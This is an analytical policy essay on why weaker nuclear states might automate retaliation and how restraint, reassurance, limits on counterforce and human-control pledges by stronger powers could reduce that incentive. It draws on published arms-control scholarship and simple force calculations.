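# How stronger powers could reduce weaker states' incentives to automate nuclear launch

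## Automated launch, weaker nuclear states and the options open to stronger ones

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as outsiders can tell, each still requires a person to act before a weapon is launched. An automated launch system would remove that requirement because, once switched on, it could fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision. The idea dates from the Cold War, and it could appeal to a state that expects to fare badly in the first hour of a nuclear war. If a surprise attack could kill the state's leaders, or destroy its missiles before anyone ordered them to fire, its threat to retaliate becomes less credible. A system that would retaliate regardless makes the threat credible again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground,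 and cites the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent.

Automation makes retaliation swift and certain, which gives an enemy who knows about it less reason to attack, but it also means that a false alarm can start a nuclear war with nobody in a position to stop it. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, weigh both effects and rank automated retaliation as the riskiest use of AI in nuclear command. The United States and its allies therefore have a stake in what Russia and North Korea decide. They may also have some influence over the decision, because Russia and North Korea fear their forces.

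### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, rules, sensors and communications through which a state orders or withholds the use of its nuclear weapons. The American version is the best documented. It includes perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how it would work during a large Russian first strike.

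Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines first, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight. The system is designed to use both so that one faulty sensor cannot by itself lead to a confirmed warning of attack. The satellite alert goes to a command post in Colorado, where analysts check whether it is real and work out where the missiles are heading. If they judge the alert to be real, a series of conference calls begins, first to assess the threat, then to manage the response, and finally to send orders. In 1979 a training tape set off a false warning that led only to the first kind of call.

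Only the American president can order a nuclear launch. The National Security Council wrote that rule down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Dumbacher's *Who can start nuclear war* explains that the rule is partly a guard against rogue commanders and mistakes in the silos. An aide follows the president with a briefcase of war plans. To order a launch, the president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks an option, which the Pentagon's command center turns into a short encrypted "emergency action message". The message travels by several routes at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check it against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also carry an electronic lock that opens only with the right code.

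All of this has to happen within 15 to 30 minutes if the missiles come from another continent, and within a few minutes if they come from a nearby submarine.

Russia's chain is similar, but the human check comes later. Hruby and Miller report that when Russian sensors record a launch, an automated warning goes to the leadership, while a duty officer reports on a separate channel that the warning went out and may argue for blocking it. The analysts in Colorado, by contrast, have to believe an alert before it goes to the leadership. Outsiders know much less about North Korea's chain, although the country has practiced authenticating launch orders in exercises.

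### Between a human decision and an automatic one

Under what American planners call the "always/never" rule, a command system must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and are never used without that order. Most steps toward automation make the weapons more likely to work when ordered, but also more likely to be used without an order.

At the human-controlled end of the scale, one leader decides whether to launch. The leader can wait rather than rely on radar warnings, because the state's forces can absorb an attack ("ride it out") and still retaliate.

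Under pre-delegation, the leader shares some of that power by giving subordinate commanders advance authority to launch under stated conditions. In a similar arrangement, each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling submarine captains what to do if all communication is lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry similar letters. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, has proposed a variant called "decide under attack", in which the president would state, once missiles appeared to be in flight, what should happen if he died. The crews would act on these instructions only after confirming several nuclear explosions and waiting some hours. In all these cases a person makes the decision, but before knowing the facts.

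Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. The leader still decides whether to fire but loses most of the time for deciding, so the decision depends heavily on the sensors. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions or ride out the whole attack. The forces for a fast launch exist. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

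The next step is semi-automatic retaliation, in which sensors and rules release launch authority but a human crew must still act before missiles launch, as in the Soviet Perimeter system. Automated launch is the same arrangement without the crew.

Automating nuclear launch does not require modern AI. Hruby and Miller distinguish rules-based systems, which follow "if this, then that" instructions written by people, from machine learning, which infers patterns from data. An aircraft autopilot is rules-based, and an automated retaliation system could be too. Both kinds can fail badly, a rules-based system in situations nobody wrote a rule for, and a learning system in situations unlike its training data. There is very little real data on nuclear attacks to train a learning system on.

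The phrase "human in the loop" does little to distinguish these arrangements. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states have no shared definition of it, and a semi-automatic system with one obedient officer in a bunker could qualify.

Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter as a backup to its main command system, and according to unconfirmed press accounts, it uses some AI. North Korea's 2022 law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, but nobody has shown publicly that a machine exists to carry it out. No state is known to have given machine learning control of launch, and Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's main role in nuclear command is still in support work such as maintenance and training.

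### How one side's protection becomes the other side's fear

Suppose a small nuclear state has ten missiles, each with one warhead, and faces an opponent with hundreds.

If an opponent strikes first and destroys seven of a weaker state's ten nuclear weapons on the ground, it has carried out a counterforce attack, meaning a nuclear or conventional attack intended to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons. Conventional weapons can already do this to a limited extent. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda estimated the fleet at about 60 afterwards, down from about 67.

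Missile defense is the interception of missiles in flight. If a small state fired its last three missiles, an opponent with missile defense could shoot down two of them. Israel has repeatedly intercepted Houthi missiles, hitting some of them in space with its Arrow-3 interceptors.

Damage limitation means reducing the harm an opponent's nuclear weapons could do, by destroying them first or intercepting them. If a stronger state can cut the number of warheads that reach it from ten to one, it prevents nine explosions, an aim that is hard to fault. But the small state loses nine-tenths of its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. The classic way to keep that ability is a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find.

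The opponent might also bomb the leader's bunker instead of the missiles. This is decapitation, an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces. All ten missiles would survive, but nobody would be left to order their use. Automated launch addresses this threat more directly than extra missiles would.

Reassurance directly addresses a weaker state's fear of attack, through words or actions meant to convince it that it will not be attacked if it does not attack. A modest example would be flying bombers home from a forward base at the end of an exercise and publicly explaining why.

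But the purpose of equipment is rarely obvious. Hruby and Miller describe a proposed American network of satellites for tracking hypersonic missiles, which maneuver and stay hidden from ground radar until late in their flight. Americans would see the satellites as calming because they add minutes of warning, while Russians would probably see them as part of a system for shooting down Russian missiles, and both views would have some merit.

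### Weaker in what sense?

Russia is not weaker than the United States by warhead count. The figures below are estimates for the start of 2026 from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep updating. The stockpile is the warheads the military holds for use. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
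|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| North Korea | 0 | about 60 | about 60 |

In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile slightly higher, at about 4,600. The New START treaty, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its own counting rules, expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Russian officials said they would keep to the treaty's central limits as long as Washington did.

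Russia has many nuclear warheads but is weaker in non-nuclear military technology. Its published nuclear policy of 2020 lists foreign missile defenses and precise non-nuclear weapons among the dangers that its nuclear forces exist to counter. Russia has also funded a range of new weapons designed to get around missile defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an American online defense magazine. Kristensen and Korda write that the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in Ukraine could deepen its reliance on nuclear ones. A first strike that disarmed Russia would have to find and destroy a very large force, some of it at sea, and Russian planners may well overrate the danger. But Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make a state quick to launch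 in a crisis.

North Korea is weaker in nearly every respect, and the reasons for its worries are much easier to see. It has a few dozen warheads against thousands. It relies on mobile launchers to help its missiles survive an attack, and its submarine-launched missiles were still in development at the time of Hruby and Miller's study.

Estimates of the size of North Korea's arsenal varied widely in 2026. Kristensen and colleagues think it has assembled about 60 warheads and made enough material for at least 90. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives 60 to 100 as of July, with capacity for another 7 to 18 a year. President Trump said 57 in August. The next day South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament 80 to 120, and later explained that he had been quoting a private institute (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*,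 2026). The estimates may differ partly because some count finished warheads and others count possible ones. The arsenal's growth is not in dispute. On December 2 an analyst at South Korea's state defense research institute said that the number of usable warheads had risen considerably (Bae, *Segye Ilbo*, 2026).

A larger arsenal could in principle make North Korea less nervous, since more missiles would survive an attack, but it would not reassure a leader who expects to be the first target.

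### What stronger powers could do, and what competes with it

The United States and its allies have six broad options:

- They could limit counterforce, by building fewer of the weapons best suited to destroying Russian or North Korean missiles or by basing them farther away.
- They could renounce decapitation, promising not to attack an opponent's leaders or their links to their forces.
- They could limit missile defense, so that an opponent could count on some of its missiles getting through.
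- They could offer reassurance that no attack will come unless the other side attacks first.
- They could keep up risk-reduction measures, meaning agreed practices such as hotlines and launch notices that lower the chance of war by mistake without cutting arsenals.
- They could make human-control pledges, public commitments that people, not machines, will decide on nuclear use, and press others to do the same.

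The first three options would require the stronger side to give up some of its ability to protect itself. If deterrence failed, counterforce strikes and interceptors would limit the damage, and against an arsenal as small as North Korea's they might save a large share of the people at risk. A government that gave them up would accept a worse outcome in a war in exchange for a lower chance of war, and it could not be sure how large either effect would be.

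Allies complicate the bargain further, because a promise of restraint that calms North Korea could alarm South Korea. Under extended deterrence, the United States promises to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Hays notes that confidence in this promise reduces their incentive to build their own. Ahn told parliament in August that South Korea has no plans to build nuclear weapons and must strengthen its defense under the nuclear deterrence framework with Washington. A month earlier, Han wanted the alliance to respond to North Korea's growing arsenal with "integrated nuclear sharing", which is close to the opposite of restraint.

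## Theory: which motives for automation an outside power can change

A state might automate nuclear retaliation because it fears losing its leaders or its missiles in an attack, because it wants others to believe its threats, or because its leader distrusts the officers who would have to fire. Restraint by the United States could ease the fears about leaders and missiles, but it would do much less about the other two motives.

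Theorists have reached these conclusions mostly by deduction. In the early 1990s, Peter Feaver built a general framework in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* because reliable data on these states' command systems were scarce. Such data are still scarce, and in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) ranks command systems among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

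### Four motives

A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war can have a machine give the launch order afterwards. The machine does not protect the missiles, so it is useful only if some of them survive the attack. An opponent that credibly renounced attacks on leaders and their communications would remove much of the reason to build such a machine.

A state that fears a disarming strike worries that, even if its leader survives, its missiles may be destroyed before anyone has confirmed the warning and decided to fire. A machine could fire them within seconds of an alert, which amounts to launch on warning without a human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that AI may speed up conventional war so much that a state fears collapsing before it can respond. A promise to spare the leader does not ease the fear of a disarming strike,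 but limits on counterforce do, because they leave more missiles intact while people decide whether to fire.

The coercive motive is to make nuclear threats more credible, and it has little to do with fear of attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's question of how a state can threaten nuclear war when carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schelling answered that it can raise the risk of disaster without quite choosing it. A climber roped to another cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge. In the game of chicken, where two cars race toward each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window. Public threats, pre-delegation and forces on high alert all work a little like this, but each still leaves a person who could back down. A computer would not back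 down unless someone had programmed it to. For example, Russia might invade Estonia and announce that its missiles will launch automatically if NATO intervenes. Survey experiments with British politicians and members of the public gave modest and uneven support to the idea that automation makes such threats more credible.

It is hard to make a threat credible by automating launch, because nobody can see software. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a state that automated without being able to prove it would run the danger and gain no leverage. Proof would probably mean revealing the program's code, which an enemy could search for flaws. And if automated threats do work, bluffing is cheaper than building the system.

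Limiting counterforce or promising to spare leaders would not remove a state's motive to automate for coercion. A Russia with a perfectly safe arsenal could still want Estonia. A state losing a conventional war has more reason to gamble on a threat of automated launch. Its opponent could weaken that motive by letting it win, but this would concede what the threat was meant to obtain.

Distrust of subordinates is a domestic motive for automation. Horowitz and his coauthors suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate so that a few trusted people can control the whole force. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, finds that distrust of the military usually produces tight central control, which leaves the arsenal exposed if an enemy kills the people at the center. A distrustful dictator therefore has more to fear from decapitation than a leader who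 can rely on his generals. Arceneaux lists domestic instability and leaders' relations with their armed forces among the things outsiders can hardly change.

### When automation looks worth the risk

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states least sure of their ability to retaliate will accept the most risk from automation. A simple inequality makes the trade explicit. A state should automate if

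q(s_a − s_h)B > (f_a − f_h)C

where:

- q is the yearly chance of an attack meant to disable its nuclear forces or leadership
- s_a and s_h are the chances that retaliation survives such an attack under an automated system and under human orders
- f_a and f_h are the yearly chances of a mistaken launch under each arrangement
- B is the value of retaliation that survives
- C is the cost of a mistaken launch

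The left side is what automation adds to retaliation, and the right side is what it adds to the risk of starting a war by mistake. All the numbers are the weaker state's own estimates, so q is high if its generals think an attack is likely, even if they are wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that B equals C and a nervous state puts the chance of a disabling attack at 2% a year. It thinks its ability to retaliate would survive such an attack 40% of the time if humans had to order the launch and 90% of the time if a machine could. The left side is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, so the state would accept up to one percentage point of added risk of a mistaken launch each year. Over 30 years, that added risk compounds to about a one-in-four chance of an accidental nuclear war.

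If the stronger side's restraint cuts the perceived chance of attack to 0.5% and raises the survival of human-ordered retaliation to 70%, the machine's advantage shrinks to 20 percentage points. The tolerable added risk then falls to 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.1% a year, so a machine that only just met the earlier limit would have to be ten times safer. Lowering the chance of attack alone would have brought the limit down to 0.25%, and improving survival alone would have brought it down to 0.4%. Because the effects multiply, modest progress on both can lower the limit more than a large concession on one.

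Setting B equal to C favors automation. Retaliation does little for people who are already dead, and most of its value lies in deterring the attack. A mistaken launch could destroy a country that nobody was about to attack. If C is ten times B, the nervous state's limit drops from 1% to 0.1%, even if no one shows restraint. This lower limit may partly explain why states have been slow to automate.

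A state can leave an automated launch system off and activate it only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union reportedly intended with Perimeter. It then runs the added risk for the few weeks when it most expects an attack, instead of all year. The stronger side's actions during a crisis may therefore matter more than its peacetime posture.

Human control is also not always safer than automation. A leader who expects to lose everything within minutes may fire on a false warning. Former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues say Perimeter was meant to relieve that pressure by letting Soviet leaders wait, since retaliation would follow even if they died. If an automated system holds fire where a leader would panic, f_a could be lower than f_h, and the inequality would favor automation at almost any level of threat. Keeping a person in the chain also doesn't guarantee a real check on the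 machine. In 2003, American operators of the Patriot air defense system had the final decision to fire, but they trusted a mistaken radar system and shot down two friendly aircraft.

Retaliation requires both that missiles survive and that a launch order reaches them, so its chance of success is the product of those two chances, if they are independent. Suppose that after an attack human orders get through 40% of the time and a machine's orders always do. If the missiles have a 50% chance of surviving, retaliation succeeds 20% of the time with humans and 50% with the machine, a gap of 30 points. If the stronger side then limits its counterforce so thoroughly that the missiles are certain to survive, the figures become 40% and 100%, and the gap doubles to 60 points. Protecting the missiles while leaving the leader under threat could therefore make automation more attractive, unless it also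 cuts the perceived chance of attack by more than half. Where the machine's advantage is speed, protecting the missiles makes automation less attractive, because missiles that can survive an attack do not need to be launched before it lands.

| Option | What it changes | Motive it eases |
|---|---|---|
| Limit counterforce | Lowers q; raises s_h where the machine's advantage is firing first | Fear of a disarming strike |
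| Renounce decapitation | Raises s_h by sparing leaders and their links; lowers q | Fear of decapitation |
| Limit missile defense | Raises s_h, since a few surviving missiles can get through | Fear of a disarming strike |
| Reassurance | Lowers q | Both fears |
| Risk-reduction measures | Lower f_h, since a leader can pick up a telephone | None directly, but they favor human control |
| Human-control pledges | Add a political cost to automating | Potentially all four, weakly |

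To account for coercion, the left side would need another term for whatever the state hopes to gain by threatening. With that term, automation can be worthwhile even when q is zero.

### Substitutes for a machine

A state worried about its second strike can raise s_h without automating anything, but every method has drawbacks. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* adds civilian control to the two demands of the always/never rule, and measures that serve one of the three often harm another.

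Pre-delegation is the cheapest substitute for automation. President Eisenhower approved it in 1957 for cases in which there was no time to reach him, and at various times between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held the authority to launch. Feaver and Geers call it essentially free next to the cost of communications that could survive anything. But a commander who may have to act alone must be able to launch without electronic locks stopping him, and his order will look valid to everyone below him whether or not it is. The instructions can also be crude. American plans once provided, under certain conditions, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them.

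In the inequality, pre-delegation raises both s_h and f_h. A leader who distrusts his officers will expect a large rise in f_h, which makes automation more attractive to him relative to pre-delegation, its cheapest substitute.

Arceneaux and Narang both expect Kim Jong Un to hand usable weapons to his commanders early in a crisis. Arceneaux finds no evidence of electronic locks on the weapons, and Narang mentions rumors that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command, which an enemy would probably jam at once. Their evidence is thin, and Narang presents his view as a hypothesis. If they are right, Kim fears decapitation more than he fears his officers, and delegation already gives him some of the protection that automation would, so North Korea has less reason to automate than it might seem to.

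A state can also hide a successor to its leader. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that enter orbit and drop onto their target before completing a full circuit, considers how the United States might respond to the threat of a surprise attack on its leadership. In a serious crisis, the United States could move someone in the presidential line of succession to a secure site and brief that person on prepared options. The attacker could not know whether this had happened, and that uncertainty alone might deter an attack. This measure costs little and leaves the launch decision to a human. A dictator may be less willing to adopt it, since a successor with launch authority is also a rival.

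Mobile launchers and submarines protect the missiles. Submarines can also preserve the ability to order a launch, but only by delegating it to the crew. Narang notes that British crews carry everything they need to fire. If Pakistan sent a nuclear-armed submarine to sea early in a crisis, the submarine would be more likely to survive, and its crew would also gain control of the weapons.

Hardened communications are the most attractive substitute in theory because they keep both the leader and the officers in their usual roles. Feaver and Geers think a network built for every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if it were possible at all. Automation could help keep communications working without playing any part in the launch decision. Horowitz and colleagues describe long-endurance drones that replace lost satellites, and networks that repair themselves after jamming or bombing.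 Hruby and Miller rate AI for reliable communications as relatively low-risk and probably stabilizing.

An outside power can rarely supply any of this directly. Arceneaux recounts that the United States offered electronic locks to Pakistan, which refused them for fear that they would let Washington disable its weapons. Even Britain declined them, preferring to rely on military professionalism. If a close ally would not take American command technology, Russia and North Korea will not either. But the United States can avoid making the substitutes for automation useless, as it does if it trails another state's missile submarine or plans to jam its command network in the first hour of a war.

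### Why restraint is hard to believe

States that mean no harm can end up in conflict because they cannot verify each other's intentions, a problem known as the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, drew attention to wars that states could have avoided without giving up what they cared about most, and saw arms control as a way to prevent such wars.

Conventional war makes the dilemma worse. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen argues that ordinary land, sea and air operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons even when nobody wants to escalate and nothing has malfunctioned. An air force might bomb radars to protect its pilots and thereby blind the opponent to an incoming nuclear attack. The target would see q jump and s_h collapse within a day. Posen had warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that leaders must recognize these pressures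 in advance to avoid decisions they never meant to make. A peacetime promise to limit counterforce may therefore do little to reduce the incentive to automate if the plan for a conventional war would destroy the same targets.

Promises also face a commitment problem. A government may sincerely renounce decapitation and then find, once war begins, that killing the enemy's leader looks like the best way to save its own cities. The weaker state can foresee this and discount the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores technical remedies, all speculative. One is an "active shield" that would keep weapons locked until it detected an enemy attack. Another would lock or degrade a state's key military assets if that state struck first. Both need a definition of a first strike, and each side would lobby for one it privately knew how to cheat. A limit on where weapons can operate is simpler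 to enforce, because the device only has to determine its own location. By the same logic, an agreement to keep certain aircraft or missiles out of a region should be easier to believe than a promise never to attack a leader, even though the promise addresses decapitation more directly.

A stronger power's rhetoric can still do damage. In 2018 John Bolton, then the American national security advisor, spoke of a "Libya model" for North Korea, whose leaders remembered that Muammar Qaddafi had been overthrown and killed after giving up his nuclear weapons program. Arceneaux calls dropping such talk an easy adjustment but expects it to reassure only a little. Moving forces away from a border would be more convincing, and if those forces returned, the weaker state would have more time to negotiate before they arrived.

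Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, explains why such actions persuade. A costly signal requires the sender to risk or give up something. It carries information when a trustworthy state would send it and an untrustworthy one would not. Both kinds of state lose if another state exploits their restraint, but one planning an attack also gives up the chance to attack, so it has more reason to refuse.

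Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 2 to a benign state, and exploiting the other side's restraint is worth 1. For a hostile state, those values are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if both compete and −1 if it alone holds back. If the two states meet only once, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other side is more likely benign than not. If they meet twice, the first meeting can serve as a test. When its stakes are too low, hostile states also cooperate, hoping to win trust they can exploit later. When the stakes are too high, benign states will not take the risk. Cooperation therefore reveals a state's type only when the stakes are between these extremes.

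Kydd finds that some suitable first step always exists, however deep the mistrust, but the payoffs show that the range of workable stakes can be narrow. If each side gives the other a one-in-three chance of being benign, the first step works when its stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the second. At one in ten, its stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25 times those of the second, which is a finer distinction than governments can measure.

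Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums in a laboratory at Purdue University. Each player knew his or her own type and the odds that the other player was benign. Signals carried more information at higher stakes. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Intermediate stakes produced the most cooperation later, as Kydd predicts. Yet when players began with a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, pairs who were both benign still failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are very different from military planners, and states have more than two rounds in which to learn. But Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions favorable to cooperation, and Pyongyang probably puts the chance that Washington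 is benign below one in three, so a single gesture is unlikely to change q much.

The model assumes that each side would lose equally if the other exploited its restraint, but a powerful state would lose less. The United States could withdraw a few bombers from Asia at almost no risk to itself, even if it planned to attack North Korea later. The steps that such a state finds easiest to offer are therefore likely to reveal the least about its intentions.

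### Would a reassured opponent grow bolder?

Reassurance could succeed and still do harm, because a government that no longer fears for its arsenal might feel free to seize territory. Arceneaux warns that withdrawing forces too far could let an expansionist state use force against its neighbors. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, would add that an aggressor has every reason to accept concessions and wait for a better moment. Some scholars believe, on evidence that others dispute, that nuclear superiority wins concessions in a crisis. If they are right, a state that limits counterforce gives up bargaining power as well as protection.

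A stronger power can leave an opponent's nuclear deterrent secure and still resist its conquests. NATO, for example, could station more troops in Estonia without planning to attack the Kremlin's command bunkers. Arceneaux recommends a similar combination of fewer threats to a regime's survival and clearer warnings that using nuclear weapons would be self-defeating. The two reinforce each other, because a leader who expects an attack whatever he does gains nothing by holding back.

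Fear does not guarantee caution either. Arceneaux describes a crisis in which neither side initially wants a nuclear exchange, but North Korea mistakes a military exercise for the start of an invasion and readies its weapons. American intelligence notices, and Washington must decide whether to strike before North Korea can launch them.

This reply is most convincing for a promise not to attack leaders and their communications, because troops can defend a border without plans to kill the other side's leaders. The promise can also lapse if the other side uses nuclear weapons first, which preserves the threat to its leaders where it is most useful, in deterring nuclear first use. The reply is weaker when the same forces both deter an invasion and threaten the weaker state's nuclear weapons. Long-range conventional missiles that could halt an invasion of South Korea could also destroy launchers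 in the North, so withdrawing them would ease Kim's fear of losing his launchers but also tempt him to invade.

Making a state feel secure does even less to discourage automation if the state wants to coerce others. Schwartz and Horowitz think a secure second strike would reduce the incentive to automate, "at least for defensive purposes". A Russia that felt safe at home would have less need for automated retaliation, but it could still automate launch to deter NATO from defending Estonia.

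## Force calculations: what limits on counterforce would cost and achieve

A weaker state's fear of a disarming strike depends on how many of its missiles it expects to survive. Outsiders can estimate that number from public data on missile accuracy, satellites and roads. The estimates are rough because governments keep the best data secret, but they still indicate how much protection the United States would give up by limiting counterforce and how much safer the other side would become.

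### Twenty launchers

A strike on mobile missiles has four steps. The attacker must find each launcher, a large truck that carries and fires a missile. It must track the truck until a weapon arrives, hit it, and assess the damage so that it can fire again at whatever it missed. A launcher survives if any of the first three steps fails, so the chance of destroying it is the three success rates multiplied together. An attacker that finds 97% of the launchers, tracks 97% of those and hits 96% of the ones it tracks will destroy about 90% of them all.

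Even a high chance of destroying each launcher can leave a low chance of destroying all 20. If p is the chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 20 is p²⁰, and 20(1 − p) survive on average.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance of destroying all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with good damage assessment can move down the table by shooting again at the launchers it missed. If the second shot is as good as the first, a 90% kill rate becomes 99%. But the attacker can't target launchers it never found, and the crews of the surviving launchers may fire before the second shot arrives.

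The table also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. That is probably wrong, because all 20 crews have the same training and equipment and are hiding from the same sensors. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker's sensors work perfectly and all 20 launchers are lost, and a 10% chance that new camouflage defeats the sensors and all 20 survive. Each launcher still has a 90% chance of being destroyed, and two still survive on average. But the attacker now has a 90% chance of destroying all 20, instead of 12%, and a 10% chance of facing the entire force.

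An attacker might well refuse that gamble, but the defender sees a 90% chance of losing everything. Shared weaknesses can therefore frighten the weaker state a great deal without making the stronger one much more willing to strike.

### How accuracy and sensors changed the odds

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, recalls their early claim that the United States could conceivably disarm Russia.

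Their strongest evidence concerns silos, whose locations are fixed. According to Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), half the warheads from an American Minuteman III missile landed within 183 meters of the target in 1985, and half now land within about 120 meters. The chance that two such warheads would destroy a Russian silo rose from 79% to about 96%, assuming 335-kiloton warheads and a silo that can withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. Submarine missiles improved even more. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Lieber and Press's Belfer Center summary of their own research, puts the chance that a single submarine-launched warhead destroys a silo at about 9% in 1985 and 90% today.

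Even with a 96% chance of destroying each silo, an attack on 200 silos would leave eight intact on average. Press adds that planners could once aim only two warheads at a silo, because the explosion of one might wreck the next incoming warhead, but that better accuracy has made a third practical. A 96% chance for two warheads implies that each succeeds 80% of the time, if their chances are independent. A third would then raise the chance to 99.2% and leave fewer than two silos intact on average.

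Greater accuracy also lets smaller weapons destroy the same targets. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a planner who halves the miss distance can use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Press expects conventional weapons to replace nuclear ones against more of these targets, which would spare civilians but might also make states less reluctant to strike first.

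Mobile launchers are harder to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 sorties over six weeks against Iraq's 30 or so Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Lieber and Press reply that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made hiding much harder. They are probably right that hiding has become harder, but Press concedes that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the present balance between hiding and finding precisely.

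### The dispute over damage limitation

In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States should try to keep its ability to destroy most of China's long-range missiles. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked.) China then had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, roughly 20 of them in silos. An attack with ten American submarine-launched missiles would very probably have left at most one of the silo missiles intact.

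The other 25 missiles were on trucks. If the United States could find them standing still, about 25 weapons might destroy them all. If they were moving along known roads, destroying them would take 100 to 300 nuclear warheads. But Glaser and Fetter thought China could keep them hidden by dispersing them early in a crisis and firing from sites it had not prepared in advance. Allowing for one launch failure in five, 20 missiles would then fly toward the United States. Glaser and Fetter counted a strike as useful damage limitation only if it held retaliation below a threshold. They placed that threshold somewhere between ten warheads on ten cities and the equivalent of 40 one-megaton bombs, which would be enough to kill about a fifth of Americans.

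Glaser and Fetter also argue that the attempt would be dangerous even if it failed. China could protect itself by pre-delegating launch authority or preparing to launch on warning. Once China began dispersing its missiles, the United States would have a reason to strike before it finished, and China, knowing this, would disperse them sooner. They see little benefit to weigh against these risks, since American and Japanese conventional forces already deter an attack on Japan.

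Three critics replied to Glaser and Fetter in *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, an exchange of letters (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017). Two of them, Brendan Green and Austin Long, argue that Glaser and Fetter favor China by counting its countermeasures but not the possible US responses. Decoys can fool a radar, but a second kind of sensor might tell them from real launchers. Tunnels hide launchers only until someone maps the entrances. Crews on patrol have to coordinate fuel, rest and repairs, and any radio message might reveal their location.

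Green and Long also doubt that China would pre-delegate. Like Arceneaux, they expect authoritarian governments to insist on tight control, and they point to the Soviet Union, which required at least three members of its high command to authorize a launch. They count this distrust of subordinates in favor of damage limitation, but it also gives such governments a motive to automate launch.

Glaser and Fetter answered with a calculation that makes every assumption in the attacker's favor. If a launcher can drive across the Gobi Desert at 65 kilometers an hour in any direction, it could be anywhere within a circle of about 3,300 square kilometers when the warheads arrive, 30 minutes after it was last seen. All 1,490 American missile warheads would cover 25,000 to 60,000 square kilometers with enough blast to destroy such a truck, so the entire force would destroy only 8 to 20 launchers. An attacker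 could do better by tracking the trucks continuously and redirecting warheads in flight, but warheads that accept new instructions could be jammed or hacked.

Matthew Kroenig, the third critic, rejects the idea of a threshold. He argues that any president would want to save as many Americans as possible, so every warhead destroyed has value. He would keep American superiority even though China could always retaliate to some extent. Glaser and Fetter respond that he counts the lives saved in a war but not the added chance of war.

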